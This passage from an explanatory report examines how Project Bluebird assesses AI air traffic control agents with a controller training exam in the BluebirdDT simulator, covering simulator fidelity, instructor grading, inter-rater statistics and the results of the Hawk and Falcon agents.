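| Coordination | 2: meet the agreed exit conditions; revise an agreement that an aircraft cannot meet | 2: coordinate with others in good time; follow the set procedures | 4: agree headings with the next sector, hand over by radar, resolve conflicts jointly with neighbours, speak concisely |
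| Controlling | 19: monitor traffic, allow for aircraft performance, choose suitable techniques, correct own errors, keep traffic efficient | 1: allow for wind | 6: check aircraft's identity and reported altitude, handle aircraft without a transponder, apply some rules on levels and services |
| Communication | 1: transfer aircraft to the next sector in time | – | 9: use standard phrases, check readbacks, put transmissions in order, speak clearly |
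| Human factors | – | – | All of it, with no separate criteria |

The largest omission is radio communication. Agents send text commands in a fixed format, and BluebirdDT lets them send several at once. A controller has to speak to one crew at a time, which allows three clearances a minute at 20 seconds per exchange, as in the time budget above. An agent could do well in the test by turning six aircraft at once to solve a conflict, but a controller would need two minutes to give the same instructions by radio. In that time, the last aircraft would fly 16 nautical miles at 480 knots.

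A data link would remove much of this limit, but the agent would still have to cope with crews who reply late, refuse or misunderstand. BluebirdDT's simple simulated pilot can delay an instruction or follow a mistaken version of it, so testers could add such cases without building a voice system. They should do so before relying on a result for any agent that will communicate with real crews.

Leaving out human factors is easier to defend, because attitude to training means little for software. But resilience after mistakes has an equivalent in software. After a poor clearance, an agent may recover in an orderly way, or it may issue a series of corrections that makes the traffic harder to understand. Carvell and colleagues call translating human factors for machines a critical part of future work. A provider would also want to know whether the agent signals when it can't handle a situation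 and whether it accepts a controller's intervention, but MBT has no criteria for either.

In the test, the agent must meet agreements with neighbouring sectors but cannot negotiate them. The level and place at which each aircraft will leave Medway are set before each run, and the exercise designers intended every exit level to be achievable. In a working sector, a controller who finds that an aircraft cannot reach its exit level in time calls the next sector and asks to change it. The neighbour may refuse, offer another level, or need a reply within seconds. An agent that reliably meets fixed agreements could still negotiate poorly, and its mistakes would affect both sectors.

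MBT also omits a less obvious part of controller training, which is checking the data. Trainees learn to confirm that a radar target is the aircraft they think it is and that its reported altitude is right. Agents in MBT don't have to, and even aircraft without a transponder appear to them as if they had one. This is convenient for research, but an agent that has only been given correct data may be confidently wrong when the data is wrong.

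Wind is partly in scope because testers can switch it off if an agent cannot handle it. Anyone comparing agents should check that they all faced the same wind, because wind changes both an aircraft's ground speed and the heading it needs.

### What the exam assumes about its candidates

An exam for people can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. An instructor who has watched a trainee resolve ten crossing conflicts can reasonably expect the eleventh to go well, even if one of the aircraft is an unfamiliar type. An agent may resolve the same ten and fail on the eleventh because an aircraft climbs more slowly than any it has handled, or because none of its rules covers that combination of traffic. Three half-hour runs are therefore weaker evidence of an agent's ability than of a trainee's, even if both get the same grades.

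The same exercise can also test different abilities in people and software. Busy traffic is hard for trainees partly because they have to divide their attention. One of the MBT criteria is "Maintains focus despite varying traffic levels", which software can probably meet easily, although it may run more slowly as traffic grows. Recognising that something odd is happening may be much harder for an agent, and the planned exercises of a basic course rarely test this.

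Agents also get far more practice. BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed. If a formative exercise lasts half an hour, an agent can finish one in 36 seconds and run 2,400 in a day, which is equivalent to 80 times the whole course. Hiding the exam exercises prevents an agent from memorising them, but they take place in Medway, the same sector as the practice exercises. An agent may therefore have learned little that it could use in other sectors.

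Keane and colleagues propose wider testing, in which an agent faces all 12 versions of the Medway assessment that trainees may receive and a representative range of traffic in each of the real sectors. They also suggest keeping some real sectors or periods of time out of the agent's training and saving them for testing, which would be a much better check on whether its skill transfers.

Trainees who pass this exam have already taken written and oral exams and spent months with instructors, and they must complete further training before they can work alone. The exam can be modest because later stages will catch many of the weaknesses it misses. For example, CAP 794 sets minimum levels of traffic density and complexity for the rating courses that follow Basic. MBT does not reach that stage, and an agent has no equivalent of the later stages unless its provider creates them.

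AI agents also differ from trainees because they can be copied. One controller's blind spot affects the traffic that person handles, but if a provider installs the same agent in 20 sectors, any blind spot it has will be present in all 20. The provider therefore needs stronger evidence about rare errors than a college needs about one trainee.

Carvell and colleagues have a good case for using the exam anyway. They chose the course because it is simpler than live control but keeps the core of the task, which most academic versions lose, and they do not present it as the full operational job. The exam can compare agents that work in very different ways, since any agent that can send commands to BluebirdDT can take it. Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents built with the simulator, ranging from hand-written rules to reinforcement learning. Instructors can also recognise a poor decision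 that no programmer thought to measure, and their written reasons help developers fix it.

They also argue that controllers and agents will work together better if both learn to the same standard. This is plausible, because a controller should find it easier to follow an agent that uses familiar techniques, but the test does not measure whether they work together better.

The exam is most useful for ruling agents out. An agent that cannot do what NATS expects of trainees after five months is not ready for harder work, whatever its scores on other benchmarks. Agents that pass can move on to a harder test.

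Colleges can find out whether their exams predict success by following candidates into their careers. NATS is starting to do this with BLADE, a recruitment tool built on BluebirdDT that it used to assess applicants in autumn 2025. NATS (2026) expects the outcomes to become clearer once the first group has gone through the college and started operational work. The project could similarly rank several agents in Medway, then check whether the order stays the same in simulations of real London sectors. If the order changed, Medway results would be a poor guide to which agent to develop further.

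### BluebirdDT

BluebirdDT is a digital twin, a simulation that uses data from a real system to match it closely. It models the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, which begins at 19,500 feet. The airspace has 32 basic sectors, which the centre combines into 5 to 15 sectors at any one time. The project has data on more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar tracks, flight plans, clearances and weather.

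Users choose one or more sectors for an agent to control, and the simulator replays recorded traffic in the rest. The agent can issue 11 types of clearance, for changes such as heading, level, speed and radio frequency. BluebirdDT cannot yet simulate holding patterns or conditional clearances, such as an instruction to slow down 12 miles before a given point. It also treats an instruction to fly at "this speed or less" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

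Instructors watch the agent on a display that resembles a controller's. It can show the agent's planned route for an aircraft and highlight the other aircraft that influenced the plan. Trainees can explain their plans aloud and mark them on flight strips, so instructors need something comparable to grade an agent's planning. Keane and colleagues note that some agents plan only as far as the next conflict, while others plan the whole flight through the sector.

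The simulator moves aircraft differently for London and Medway. For London, it uses a model that learned from past flights how much aircraft of the same type vary, because controllers don't know details such as an aircraft's exact weight. The model can also predict a single most likely path. Pepper and colleagues tested these single-path predictions on Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019. The average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model.

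For Medway, BluebirdDT copies ACE, the program that predicts aircraft movements in the college's own simulator. In ACE, aircraft have no hidden differences, so the same clearances in the same conditions produce the same flight. This suits an exam, because every candidate should face the same problem. But Pepper and colleagues warn that machine learning agents can learn the exact paths of a predictable simulator and then do badly with real traffic. They call such simulations an incomplete basis for evaluating agents, and that criticism applies to MBT too. Instructors partly compensate by marking down clearances that would be safe only if everything went exactly as predicted. The project plans to add realistic variation to its open-source exercises.

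### An argument for trusting the simulator

Keane and colleagues set out what the project would have to show before others could trust BluebirdDT. They use an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports detailed claims, which in turn support one overall claim. The overall claim is that the simulator has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". They also record their assumptions and reasons so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

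The argument has four parts, and each depends on the one before:

- The data that enters the simulator matches the real world.
- The simulator represents and replays that data correctly.
- Its predictions of aircraft movements match the replayed flights.
- Agents can connect to it, and people can assess them properly.

This order helps developers trace errors. Suppose an aircraft appears two miles from where it should be. The radar data may be wrong, the simulator may have lost detail by dividing time into six-second steps, or the prediction may be poor. Developers can find the cause by comparing the stages one at a time.

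Keane and colleagues describe the framework as a map of the evidence still to produce and the thresholds it must meet, and they do not claim that BluebirdDT has passed. The framework covers accuracy and fidelity, and they say that operational use would also need a safety case with stricter thresholds. They leave open whether anyone can assure the simulator and an agent separately. This is a serious question for agents that learn by trial and error, because they might come to depend on a quirk of BluebirdDT that affects no other user.

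### Does BluebirdDT reproduce the exam?

The college's designers place aircraft so that particular pairs will come into conflict. If the aircraft fly slightly differently in BluebirdDT, an agent may face an easier or harder exam than a trainee. To check for such differences, the project took records of trainees' exercises from November 2024 to June 2025 and ran BluebirdDT with the same starting positions, wind and clearances. It then compared where the aircraft went in the two simulators.

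For the three exam exercises used to assess agents, Carvell and colleagues report these results, with vertical errors converted here from flight levels of 100 feet:

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs replayed | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
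| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The thresholds were 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet (5 flight levels) vertically, each half the separation minimum. Instructors suggested these values because differences within them were unlikely to change the conflicts in an exercise. The project team manually checked the aircraft that exceeded a threshold to confirm that they had neither created an unintended conflict nor removed an intended one.

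Pepper and colleagues separately checked the 31 formative exercises, using 32 trainee runs of each. The average error for every exercise was well below the same thresholds.

These averages are very good, since an aircraft at 480 knots covers 0.26 miles in about two seconds. But a good average can still include a few aircraft with large errors, and those aircraft matter most. Exercise 3 had the smallest mean horizontal error but also the largest share of aircraft outside the thresholds.

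A small position error can remove a planned conflict or create an unplanned one. Suppose BAW123 and AEU666 are both level at 26,000 feet and flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles. The designer times them so that AEU666 is 7 miles from the crossing point when BAW123 reaches it. If nobody acts, the closest they come is 7 ÷ √2, or 4.95 miles, which is just inside the 5-mile minimum. If BluebirdDT puts AEU666 further back by 0.26 miles, the gap at the crossing grows to 7.26 miles and the closest distance to 5.13, so the planned conflict disappears. The same error in the other direction would create a conflict between aircraft timed to cross with a 7.2-mile gap, because their closest distance would fall from 5.09 miles to 4.91.

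An instructor would hardly care about this difference. Clearances that leave two aircraft to pass 5.13 miles apart do not ensure separation, so a good candidate would act in both cases. An automatic count of separation losses would include only one of them, which is another reason not to rely on the count alone.

The thresholds allow some larger errors, which are more worrying. Suppose the designer plans a gap of 6 miles at the crossing, which gives a closest distance of 4.2 miles. If AEU666 is 2 miles too far back and BAW123 is 2 miles too far forward, the gap becomes 10 miles and the closest distance 7.1 miles. The candidate now has a much easier problem, but neither aircraft would have triggered a manual check because both are within the 2.5-mile threshold. The small average errors suggest that this is rare. A more direct check would compare the closest distance between each pair of aircraft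 in the two simulators and list every pair that came within 5 miles in only one of them.

The replays have two other limits. They compare one simulator with another, so they show that BluebirdDT faithfully copies the college's exam but not that Medway's aircraft fly like real ones. They also use trainees' clearances, and an agent may control traffic in ways that no trainee would, with many small turns or unusual combinations of heading and level. The two simulators could differ more in those cases. NATS could check this by feeding the agents' clearances into the college simulator and seeing whether the aircraft end up in the same places as in BluebirdDT.

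## Running the test and grading the agent

MBT follows the college's procedure for examining trainees in the simulator. As Carvell and colleagues describe it, the test has six steps:

1. Developers run their agent on the formative exercises, and instructors comment on its performance.
2. The project team sets three summative exercises, which it has withheld until then.
3. The team briefs the instructors on MBT, including the parts of the human course that are out of scope. An instructor should not mark an agent down for failing to check a readback, for example.
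4. The agent controls the traffic alone for 30 minutes in each exercise while an instructor watches.
5. The instructor writes a report on each run, grading every competency and giving reasons.
6. A certified assessor considers the three reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

Four of the course's six competencies are graded: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. An agent passes only if all four are satisfactory.

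| Instructor's grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fully achieved | The agent met the competency in full |
| Mostly achieved | It made some minor errors |
| Partly achieved | It made significant errors that give cause for concern |
| Not achieved | It made major errors, showed no proper technique, or both |

Keeping the exercises hidden is harder when an agent takes the exam twice, because its developers have already read detailed reports on the first attempt. Carvell and colleagues list three summative exercises for assessing agents and do not mention new ones for a retest. The college has 12 versions of the assessment, so the project could use different versions each time.

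### Why there is no pass mark

Carvell and colleagues explain that trainees should get mostly full marks, and that the assessor examines every grade below "fully achieved" along with the instructor's reasons for it. The assessor has no fixed number of points to apply. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but repeated errors or a flaw in technique may. Grading is stricter for safety, where a single perceived error is often enough to reduce the grade severely.

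Suppose two agents each get "mostly achieved" for coordination in all three runs. One made three unrelated slips: it transferred an aircraft late, sent another out slightly off its route, and left a third 1,000 feet too low. The other started a climb too late in every run. A points system would score them equally, so the assessor has to read the reports to see that the second agent has a fault that will probably recur.

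NATS applies similar reasoning when it recruits people. Its *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes assessing applicants over several short runs, with feedback between runs, and looking for "safe, repeatable habits" rather than perfection on the first attempt.

The distinction between isolated errors and patterns works less well for software. A trainee who gives one bad clearance may have briefly lost concentration, but a rules-based agent that gives one because a rule is wrong will repeat it whenever the same conditions arise, even if they arise only once in three runs. Before treating an agent's error as isolated, the assessor should ask the developers what caused it and have them run variations of the same situation. BluebirdDT is fast enough to run hundreds of variations overnight, but the MBT procedure doesn't include these checks.

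Leaving the verdict to judgement also means that two assessors may apply different standards, and a provider cannot easily write the standard into a contract. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the assessor's judgement and add a minimum safety standard, such as an automatic "unsatisfactory" for any agent that fails to ensure separation in more than one run.

### Grading an invented run

The run below is invented, as are its grades. An agent controls 12 aircraft in Medway for half an hour.

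| Competency | What the instructor records | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No loss of separation. Twice, the agent climbs an aircraft through another's level because it predicts that they will pass 7 miles apart. They do, but a change in speed or wind could have brought them too close. | Partly achieved |
| Controlling | Clearances suit each aircraft's performance. One aircraft makes two unnecessary turns. | Mostly achieved |
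| Planning | The agent finds every conflict early, but leaves one climb until it is nearly too late. | Mostly achieved |
| Coordination | Eleven aircraft leave at their agreed levels. The one that climbed late leaves 2,000 feet too low. | Mostly achieved |

The safety grade is the hardest to decide. The instructor here gives "partly achieved" because the agent used the same unsafe technique twice, and ensuring separation is central to the course. An instructor who saw 7 miles as a comfortable margin might call the two climbs minor errors and give "mostly achieved".

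Suppose the other two reports describe more climbs that rely on a prediction, but no further missed exit levels. The assessor would probably judge safety unsatisfactory, because the fault appears in every run, but would probably judge the other three competencies satisfactory. The agent would then fail. If it had missed an exit level in every run, it could also fail coordination, even though no instructor had graded that competency below "mostly achieved".

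Planning is harder to grade than the other competencies because the instructor has to judge what the agent intended. If the agent doesn't display a plan, the instructor has to infer one from the results and might mistake luck for foresight. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a hypothetical case study about an agent that has passed MBT and what should count as an explanation from it. Until the project settles that question, instructors may grade planning on different evidence for different agents.

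### How far instructors agree

If another instructor would have graded the invented run differently, its result depends partly on who graded it. Carvell and colleagues tested how consistently instructors grade by replaying 19 runs of about 30 minutes each in BluebirdDT, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. At least seven college instructors graded each run independently. Their scores had a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64.

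Both statistics measure whether instructors put the runs in a similar order. Spearman's rho compares two instructors. It replaces their scores with ranks and, as *Metric Match* (2026) explains, is the ordinary Pearson correlation between those ranks. A rho of 1 means the same order, 0 means no overall relationship and −1 means the reverse order. When no runs are tied:

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

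Here n is the number of runs and d is the difference between the two ranks given to a run. Seven instructors form 21 pairs, and the mean rho is the average over all of them.

Kendall's W covers all the instructors at once. It adds up the ranks that each run receives. If the instructors agree, the best run collects all the top ranks and the worst all the bottom ones, so the totals are far apart. If they disagree, the totals are close together. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest spread possible:

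W = 12 × S ÷ (m² × (n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each run's total and the average total, and m is the number of instructors. In this made-up example, three instructors rank four runs:

| Run | Instructor A | Instructor B | Instructor C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5. The squared differences from it are 12.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 20.25, which add up to 35. Perfect agreement would give 45, so W is 35 ÷ 45, or 0.78. For the same ranks, rho is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C, an average of 0.67.

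The two results are linked by a formula:

mean rho = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

In the example, this gives (3 × 0.78 − 1) ÷ 2, or 0.67. A W of 0.64 corresponds to a mean rho of 0.58 with seven instructors and 0.59 with eight. Tied grades make the formula approximate, and allowing for that, the published figures fit together well. Because the formula links W and mean rho, the two figures express the same finding, and the second adds little support to the first.

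W also makes agreement look stronger than it is, because with seven instructors it averages one seventh, or 0.14, even when they grade at random. A mean rho of 0.59 is easier to interpret. If scores followed a bell curve without ties, two typical instructors would put a randomly chosen pair of runs in the same order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Is the agreement more than chance?

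Carvell and colleagues answered this with a permutation test. They randomly shuffled each instructor's scores across the runs, recalculated the statistics, and repeated this many times. Each instructor kept the same mix of high and low scores, but any agreement between instructors was now due to chance. The real figures were clearly higher than those from the shuffled scores.

So instructors were responding to something in the runs. But the test would also detect agreement far too weak for an exam. With seven instructors and 19 runs without ties, random rankings would give an average W of 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A W of 0.30 would be well above what chance would produce, yet it corresponds to a mean rho of only 0.18.

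Whether 0.59 counts as good agreement depends partly on the statistic and the benchmark. *On the usefulness of interrater reliability coefficients* compared 20 measures on four data sets and found that they gave very different values for the same data. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the same reviewers' scores gave a mean rho of 0.65, a W of 0.50, a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement) of 0.44 and an intraclass correlation of 0.89.

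Intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the runs rather than from the graders. The 0.89 is for the reviewers' averaged scores, which are more reliable than a single reviewer's. Carvell and colleagues also calculated intraclass correlations and report that all their measures gave similar results, but do not give the values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which covers safety testing of mental health AI, rates intraclass correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 as fair and 0.60 to 0.74 as good. If the MBT values were close to the published rho and W, they would be near the boundary between fair and good.

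MBT relies on one instructor's report for each run, so its grades don't benefit from averaging. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, if two single instructors' scores correlate at 0.59, the averages of two groups of seven would correlate at about 0.91. Averaging three instructors' scores for each run would raise the correlation to about 0.81, but would require two more people for an hour and a half per agent.

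### Agreement on order and agreement on passing

Two instructors can rank runs identically and still disagree about which are good enough. Suppose one grades four runs "fully", "fully", "mostly" and "mostly achieved", while a stricter colleague gives "mostly", "mostly", "partly" and "partly". Their rho is 1, but they disagree on every grade, and only the stricter one reports cause for concern. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) gives a general warning about this and advises treating correlation as a sign of association, not of reliability in the strict sense.

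Carvell and colleagues provide some evidence that differences in strictness weren't a large problem. One version of the intraclass correlation counts these differences as disagreement and another ignores them. The two gave similar results, which suggests that instructors were about equally strict. The researchers also compared each instructor's scores with the most common score for that run and report strong agreement, with no appreciable difference between trainees and agents. That comparison slightly overstates agreement, because each instructor's own score helps determine the most common one. It also doesn't show how often two instructors fall on opposite sides of the line between "mostly" and "partly achieved", which is probably the most important line for the verdict.

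The study's 19 runs tested the instructors who write the reports, but not the assessor's verdict. Nobody has published a test of whether two assessors who read the same three reports reach the same conclusion. Assessors have more discretion than instructors because they decide what counts as a pattern. They may also depend on what the instructors wrote down, in which case an unsafe clearance missing from a report would not affect the verdict.

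Another difficulty is that mixing trainees and agents can raise rho. Suppose ten of the 19 runs were by trainees and nine by agents, and every instructor ranked all the trainees above all the agents but ordered the runs within each group at random. Their mean rho would be about 0.75, higher than the real figure, even though they agreed only that trainees were better. The permutation test would not reveal this, because the agreement would be real, but calculating rho separately for trainees and agents would. The similar spread of scores in the two groups is reassuring but no substitute for separate values of rho, because instructors can all score close to the most common grade without ranking the runs in the same order.

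### Did instructors know which runs were by machines?

The exam's graders almost certainly knew they were assessing an agent, because the briefing covers the changes made for agents. Controllers also knew this in an earlier Bluebird trial, which Karp and Iannotta described in *Aerospace America*. Those controllers worked the sector above the agent's and then commented on its performance.

Carvell and colleagues do not report whether they concealed who was controlling in the reliability study. Even without labels, instructors might have recognised an agent when it sent several clearances at once. Keane and colleagues explain that BluebirdDT can also show an agent's plans in a distinctive colour, which would reveal the agent immediately if the project left that feature on.

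Instructors' knowledge that they are grading an AI agent could raise or lower its grades. An instructor who distrusts automation might treat an unusual turn as an error, while one who has spent months advising the developers might be generous. If all the instructors shared the same prejudice, they would agree more, as in the example of ten trainees and nine agents.

Instructors could also share a preference for familiar techniques. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), which describes another Bluebird agent due to take MBT, includes "human-likeness" among the qualities that instructors will review. Familiar techniques may make an agent easier to supervise, but a safe and efficient solution that no trainee would choose could lose marks for being unfamiliar. Grading human-likeness separately would let a provider see whether an agent was unsafe or merely unusual.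 In the same paper, interpretability replaces controlling as a graded area, so anyone comparing agents should check that instructors graded them all on the same form.

Instructors and assessors may also have an interest in the result, because NATS is a partner in developing the agents and its college supplies the instructors. For human candidates, the European Commission's regulation on controller training has a specific provision on assessors' vested interests. Using an assessor from another provider would be a simple safeguard.

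### A stronger design

The most useful change would be to conceal from instructors whether a person or an agent is controlling. The project could replay trainees' and agents' runs on the same display, hide the agents' plans, and space out clearances that an agent sent together. Spacing them out would change the traffic slightly, so the team would need to rerun the exercise and check that no conflict had appeared or disappeared. Keane and colleagues suggest using text-to-voice software to imitate radio calls, and the same artificial voice could be used for trainees and agents. Afterwards, instructors should guess whether each run was by a person or a machine. If there were equal numbers of each and the instructors were right about half the time, the concealment probably worked.

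Planning is the exception, because instructors need to see an agent's plan to grade it. They could grade the other three competencies first, then see the plan and grade planning.

The project could measure bias directly by giving instructors the same replay and telling half of them that a trainee was controlling and half that an agent was. Any consistent difference in grades would come from the label, since the traffic would be identical. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, and they could not use it often with the same small group of instructors.

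Having instructors grade the same run twice would help explain the remaining disagreement. BluebirdDT records each run in full, so an instructor could grade it again several months later. If instructors' second scores correlated with their first at only about 0.6, most of the disagreement would come from inconsistency within each person, and more graders per run would help. If they correlated at 0.9, instructors would be applying different standards, and the college could discuss cases and clarify the criteria. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* used interviews to distinguish errors from real differences in approach, and interviews would also be useful here.

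Several assessors should read the same reports without consulting each other. The 19 runs would make only six complete sets of three. If two assessors agreed on all six, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Sixty sets without a disagreement would bring that limit below 5%. NATS could use old trainee reports with the names removed, so the extra sets would take reading time but no new simulator runs.

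None of these changes would expose a mistake that all the graders make. To check for such mistakes, the project could plant known faults in some runs, such as a climb that is safe only if the pilot responds at once, and count how many instructors report them. The project should include instructors from another provider, because people who learned and teach at the same college may overlook the same things.

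## What the tested agents achieved, and what that shows

Project Bluebird has tested two of its agents in MBT, and neither has passed. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote with controllers' help, while Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes. Carvell and colleagues tested both in January 2025 and a revised Hawk in August 2025. The assessor judged safety unsatisfactory every time, though their published comments record no loss of separation by either agent.

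### How Hawk and Falcon handle the same conflict

BAW123 enters Medway at 20,000 feet and has to leave at 30,000, while AEU666 crosses its track at 26,000. The solutions below illustrate how each agent works, but an agent's actual choice would depend on the exact traffic.

Hawk's developers drew its rules from interviews with experts, instructors' comments on practice exercises, and training materials. The rules form a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to another question or to an action. Main rules deal with safety and conflicts. Iterative rules are then used to try to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. Here, a main rule might stop BAW123 at 25,000 feet, and an iterative rule would let it climb again once the two aircraft had passed each other. Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance (Procter, De Ath and colleagues,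 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*), so it would not have planned the second climb when it ordered the first.

Falcon plans the whole flight as a series of waypoints with a level at each. It starts with the most efficient plan for BAW123, probably a direct route and an uninterrupted climb. Because that plan conflicts with AEU666, Falcon marks AEU666 as relevant. It then adds any aircraft relevant to AEU666 and optimises the group's plans together.

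The algorithm is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It generates a batch of candidate plans, each of the form:

candidate = m + σ × z

Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the step size, and z is a random variation whose pattern depends on a covariance matrix. After scoring the batch, the algorithm moves m towards the best candidates, adjusts the step size and the matrix, and repeats. The matrix lets the algorithm change linked numbers together. For example, if a later climb works only with a wider turn, the algorithm gradually generates more candidates that combine the two. Falcon might end up turning AEU666 slightly so that BAW123 can climb without stopping.

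An instructor might accept either solution, but the two designs are likely to fail in different ways. Hawk's rules may not cover a situation its designers did not foresee. Falcon's plans leave only as much room between aircraft as its constraints and scoring require, so a poor definition of safety will produce efficient plans with thin margins.

### The verdicts

Carvell and colleagues report the verdicts below, where "passed" means that the assessor graded the competency satisfactory.

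| Agent and test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Revised Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

In January, both agents scored above the minimum in every competency, which means instructors saw some ability in each area. Falcon scored perfectly in coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk got higher grades than Falcon for controlling because its techniques came partly from controllers and looked familiar to instructors. The assessor still failed Hawk.

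The results don't show that rules work better than optimisation, because Hawk's developers had seven months to act on the assessor's comments and Falcon has no second result. In January, when the two took the test on equal terms, Falcon passed one competency and Hawk passed none.

Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as "close to a passing grade". That is fair by the number of competencies passed, but the others depend on the one it still lacks. They also say that current agents are nearing human controllers' proficiency in routine scenarios, but MBT isn't enough to support that claim. The exam is for people finishing a five-month basic course, and Carvell and colleagues do not publish trainees' grades on the same exercises. Without those grades, outsiders can't tell whether Hawk's result on safety would be unusual for a trainee.

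### How written comments changed Hawk

In January, the assessor noted that Hawk failed three times, across two exercises, to get an aircraft to its exit level. One aircraft missed by enough to involve two other sectors above. The assessor added that Hawk had not tried an orbit, a full circle that gives an aircraft time to lose height before it reaches the boundary. The developers changed Hawk to give exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft in all three exercises reached the agreed level.

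The assessor wrote that Hawk seemed to know about conflicts but made short-term plans that did not always consider the bigger picture. The developers revised Hawk's logic to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, the assessor saw Hawk position aircraft early for their climbs and descents. Hawk also used safe initial levels until it had confirmed that further levels were safe.

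These comments are more useful to a developer than a score. A count of three missed levels shows that something is wrong, but the remark about the orbit names a technique that a competent controller would have tried.

Hawk passed in planning, but if the revised version still chooses only one clearance at a time, the assessor was judging how well planned the traffic looked. The verdict may still be right, because good rules can produce well-planned traffic without an explicit plan. However, a controller who had to take over from Hawk halfway through a conflict would have no plan to continue, whereas Falcon could display one.

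### A clearance that needs a second instruction

An agent can fail without losing separation, as the assessor's safety comments show. Falcon never lost separation in its exercises, but the assessor found "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". The assessor also recorded six failures to ensure separation by Hawk and one unsafe clearance, apparently repaired afterwards with headings, although Hawk maintained separation throughout. Carvell and colleagues do not say which of Hawk's two tests this comment describes.

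In this example, BAW123 is at 20,000 feet and climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. AEU666 is level at 26,000 feet. Both fly at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, and both will reach the crossing point in four minutes. Agent A clears BAW123 to 25,000 feet. Agent B clears it to 30,000 feet and plans to give a second instruction two minutes later to stop the climb at 25,000 feet.

| Time | BAW123's level | Horizontal distance between aircraft | Agent A's clearance in force | Agent B's clearance in force |
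|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 20,000 ft | 45 miles | Climb to 25,000 ft | Climb to 30,000 ft |
| 2:00 | 23,000 ft | 23 miles | Climb to 25,000 ft | Stop climb at 25,000 ft |
| 3:20 | 25,000 ft | 7.5 miles | Level at 25,000 ft | Level at 25,000 ft |
| 4:00 | 25,000 ft | 0 miles | Level at 25,000 ft | Level at 25,000 ft |

The aircraft fly exactly the same paths under both agents and pass 1,000 feet apart. Both agents would therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts breaches, and the figures for fuel burn and closest distance would also be identical. The difference appears only in the record of clearances.

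A lost transmission changes nothing under Agent A, but if another transmission blocks Agent B's second instruction, BAW123 keeps climbing. At about 3:33, the aircraft are 5 miles apart horizontally and only 660 feet vertically, so they breach the separation minimum. At 4:00, both are at 26,000 feet over the same point.

The difference also matters to a supervising controller. If Agent B stopped working at 1:00, the controller would have to notice and stop the climb. On the time budget above, BAW123's crew would respond 140 seconds after the error, at 3:20, just as the aircraft passed 25,000 feet and too late to level off there. If Agent A stopped working, the controller would have no urgent conflict to solve.

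Software can find this fault by simulating what would happen after each clearance if no others followed. BluebirdDT already counts separation losses and calculates what Pepper and colleagues call "assured-safety indicators". A useful check would distinguish dangers the agent creates from those it inherits. When two aircraft enter the sector already on conflicting paths, for example, the agent should lose marks only if it leaves them that way for too long.

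If Falcon's perfect coordination came from making exit conditions a constraint, requiring every clearance to remain safe without further instructions might remove many of its safety failures. In heavy traffic, however, Falcon might then find no plan that satisfies every constraint, and its developers would have to decide what it should do in that case.

### What ninety minutes can show

Each agent controlled traffic for three half-hour runs, 1.5 hours in total. If breaches happen at random at a steady rate of r an hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So after T hours without a breach, the rate is below 3 ÷ T an hour with 95% confidence (the "rule of three").

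For a 1.5-hour test, the limit is two breaches an hour. An agent that lost separation once an hour on average would still have a 22% chance of completing the test without a breach.

Aviation's safety standards are far stricter. The lowest likelihood category in EASA's draft specifications means less than once in a billion operating hours, and showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without an event. The comparison is not exact, because the category is for the most serious hazards and most losses of separation do not end in a collision. But even showing that an agent meets a limit of one breach per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without a breach, which is 2,000 times as long as each agent was tested.

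At 50 times real speed, BluebirdDT could simulate 3,000 hours in 60 hours. Testing against a limit of one breach per million hours would take about 25 days on 100 machines. The traffic would have to vary, because Medway's aircraft respond identically to identical clearances. If Hawk also always makes the same choice in the same situation, repeating an exercise adds no evidence. However many hours the developers simulate, the result applies to real traffic only as far as the simulator matches it.

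The instructors' reports are more informative for such a short test. Six failures to ensure separation in 1.5 hours is a rate of four an hour, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 9. If a later version had none in three comparable runs, that would be reasonable evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, all six failures would occur in the earlier version's runs only one time in 64. This calculation treats failures as independent, but one bad rule could cause several of them.

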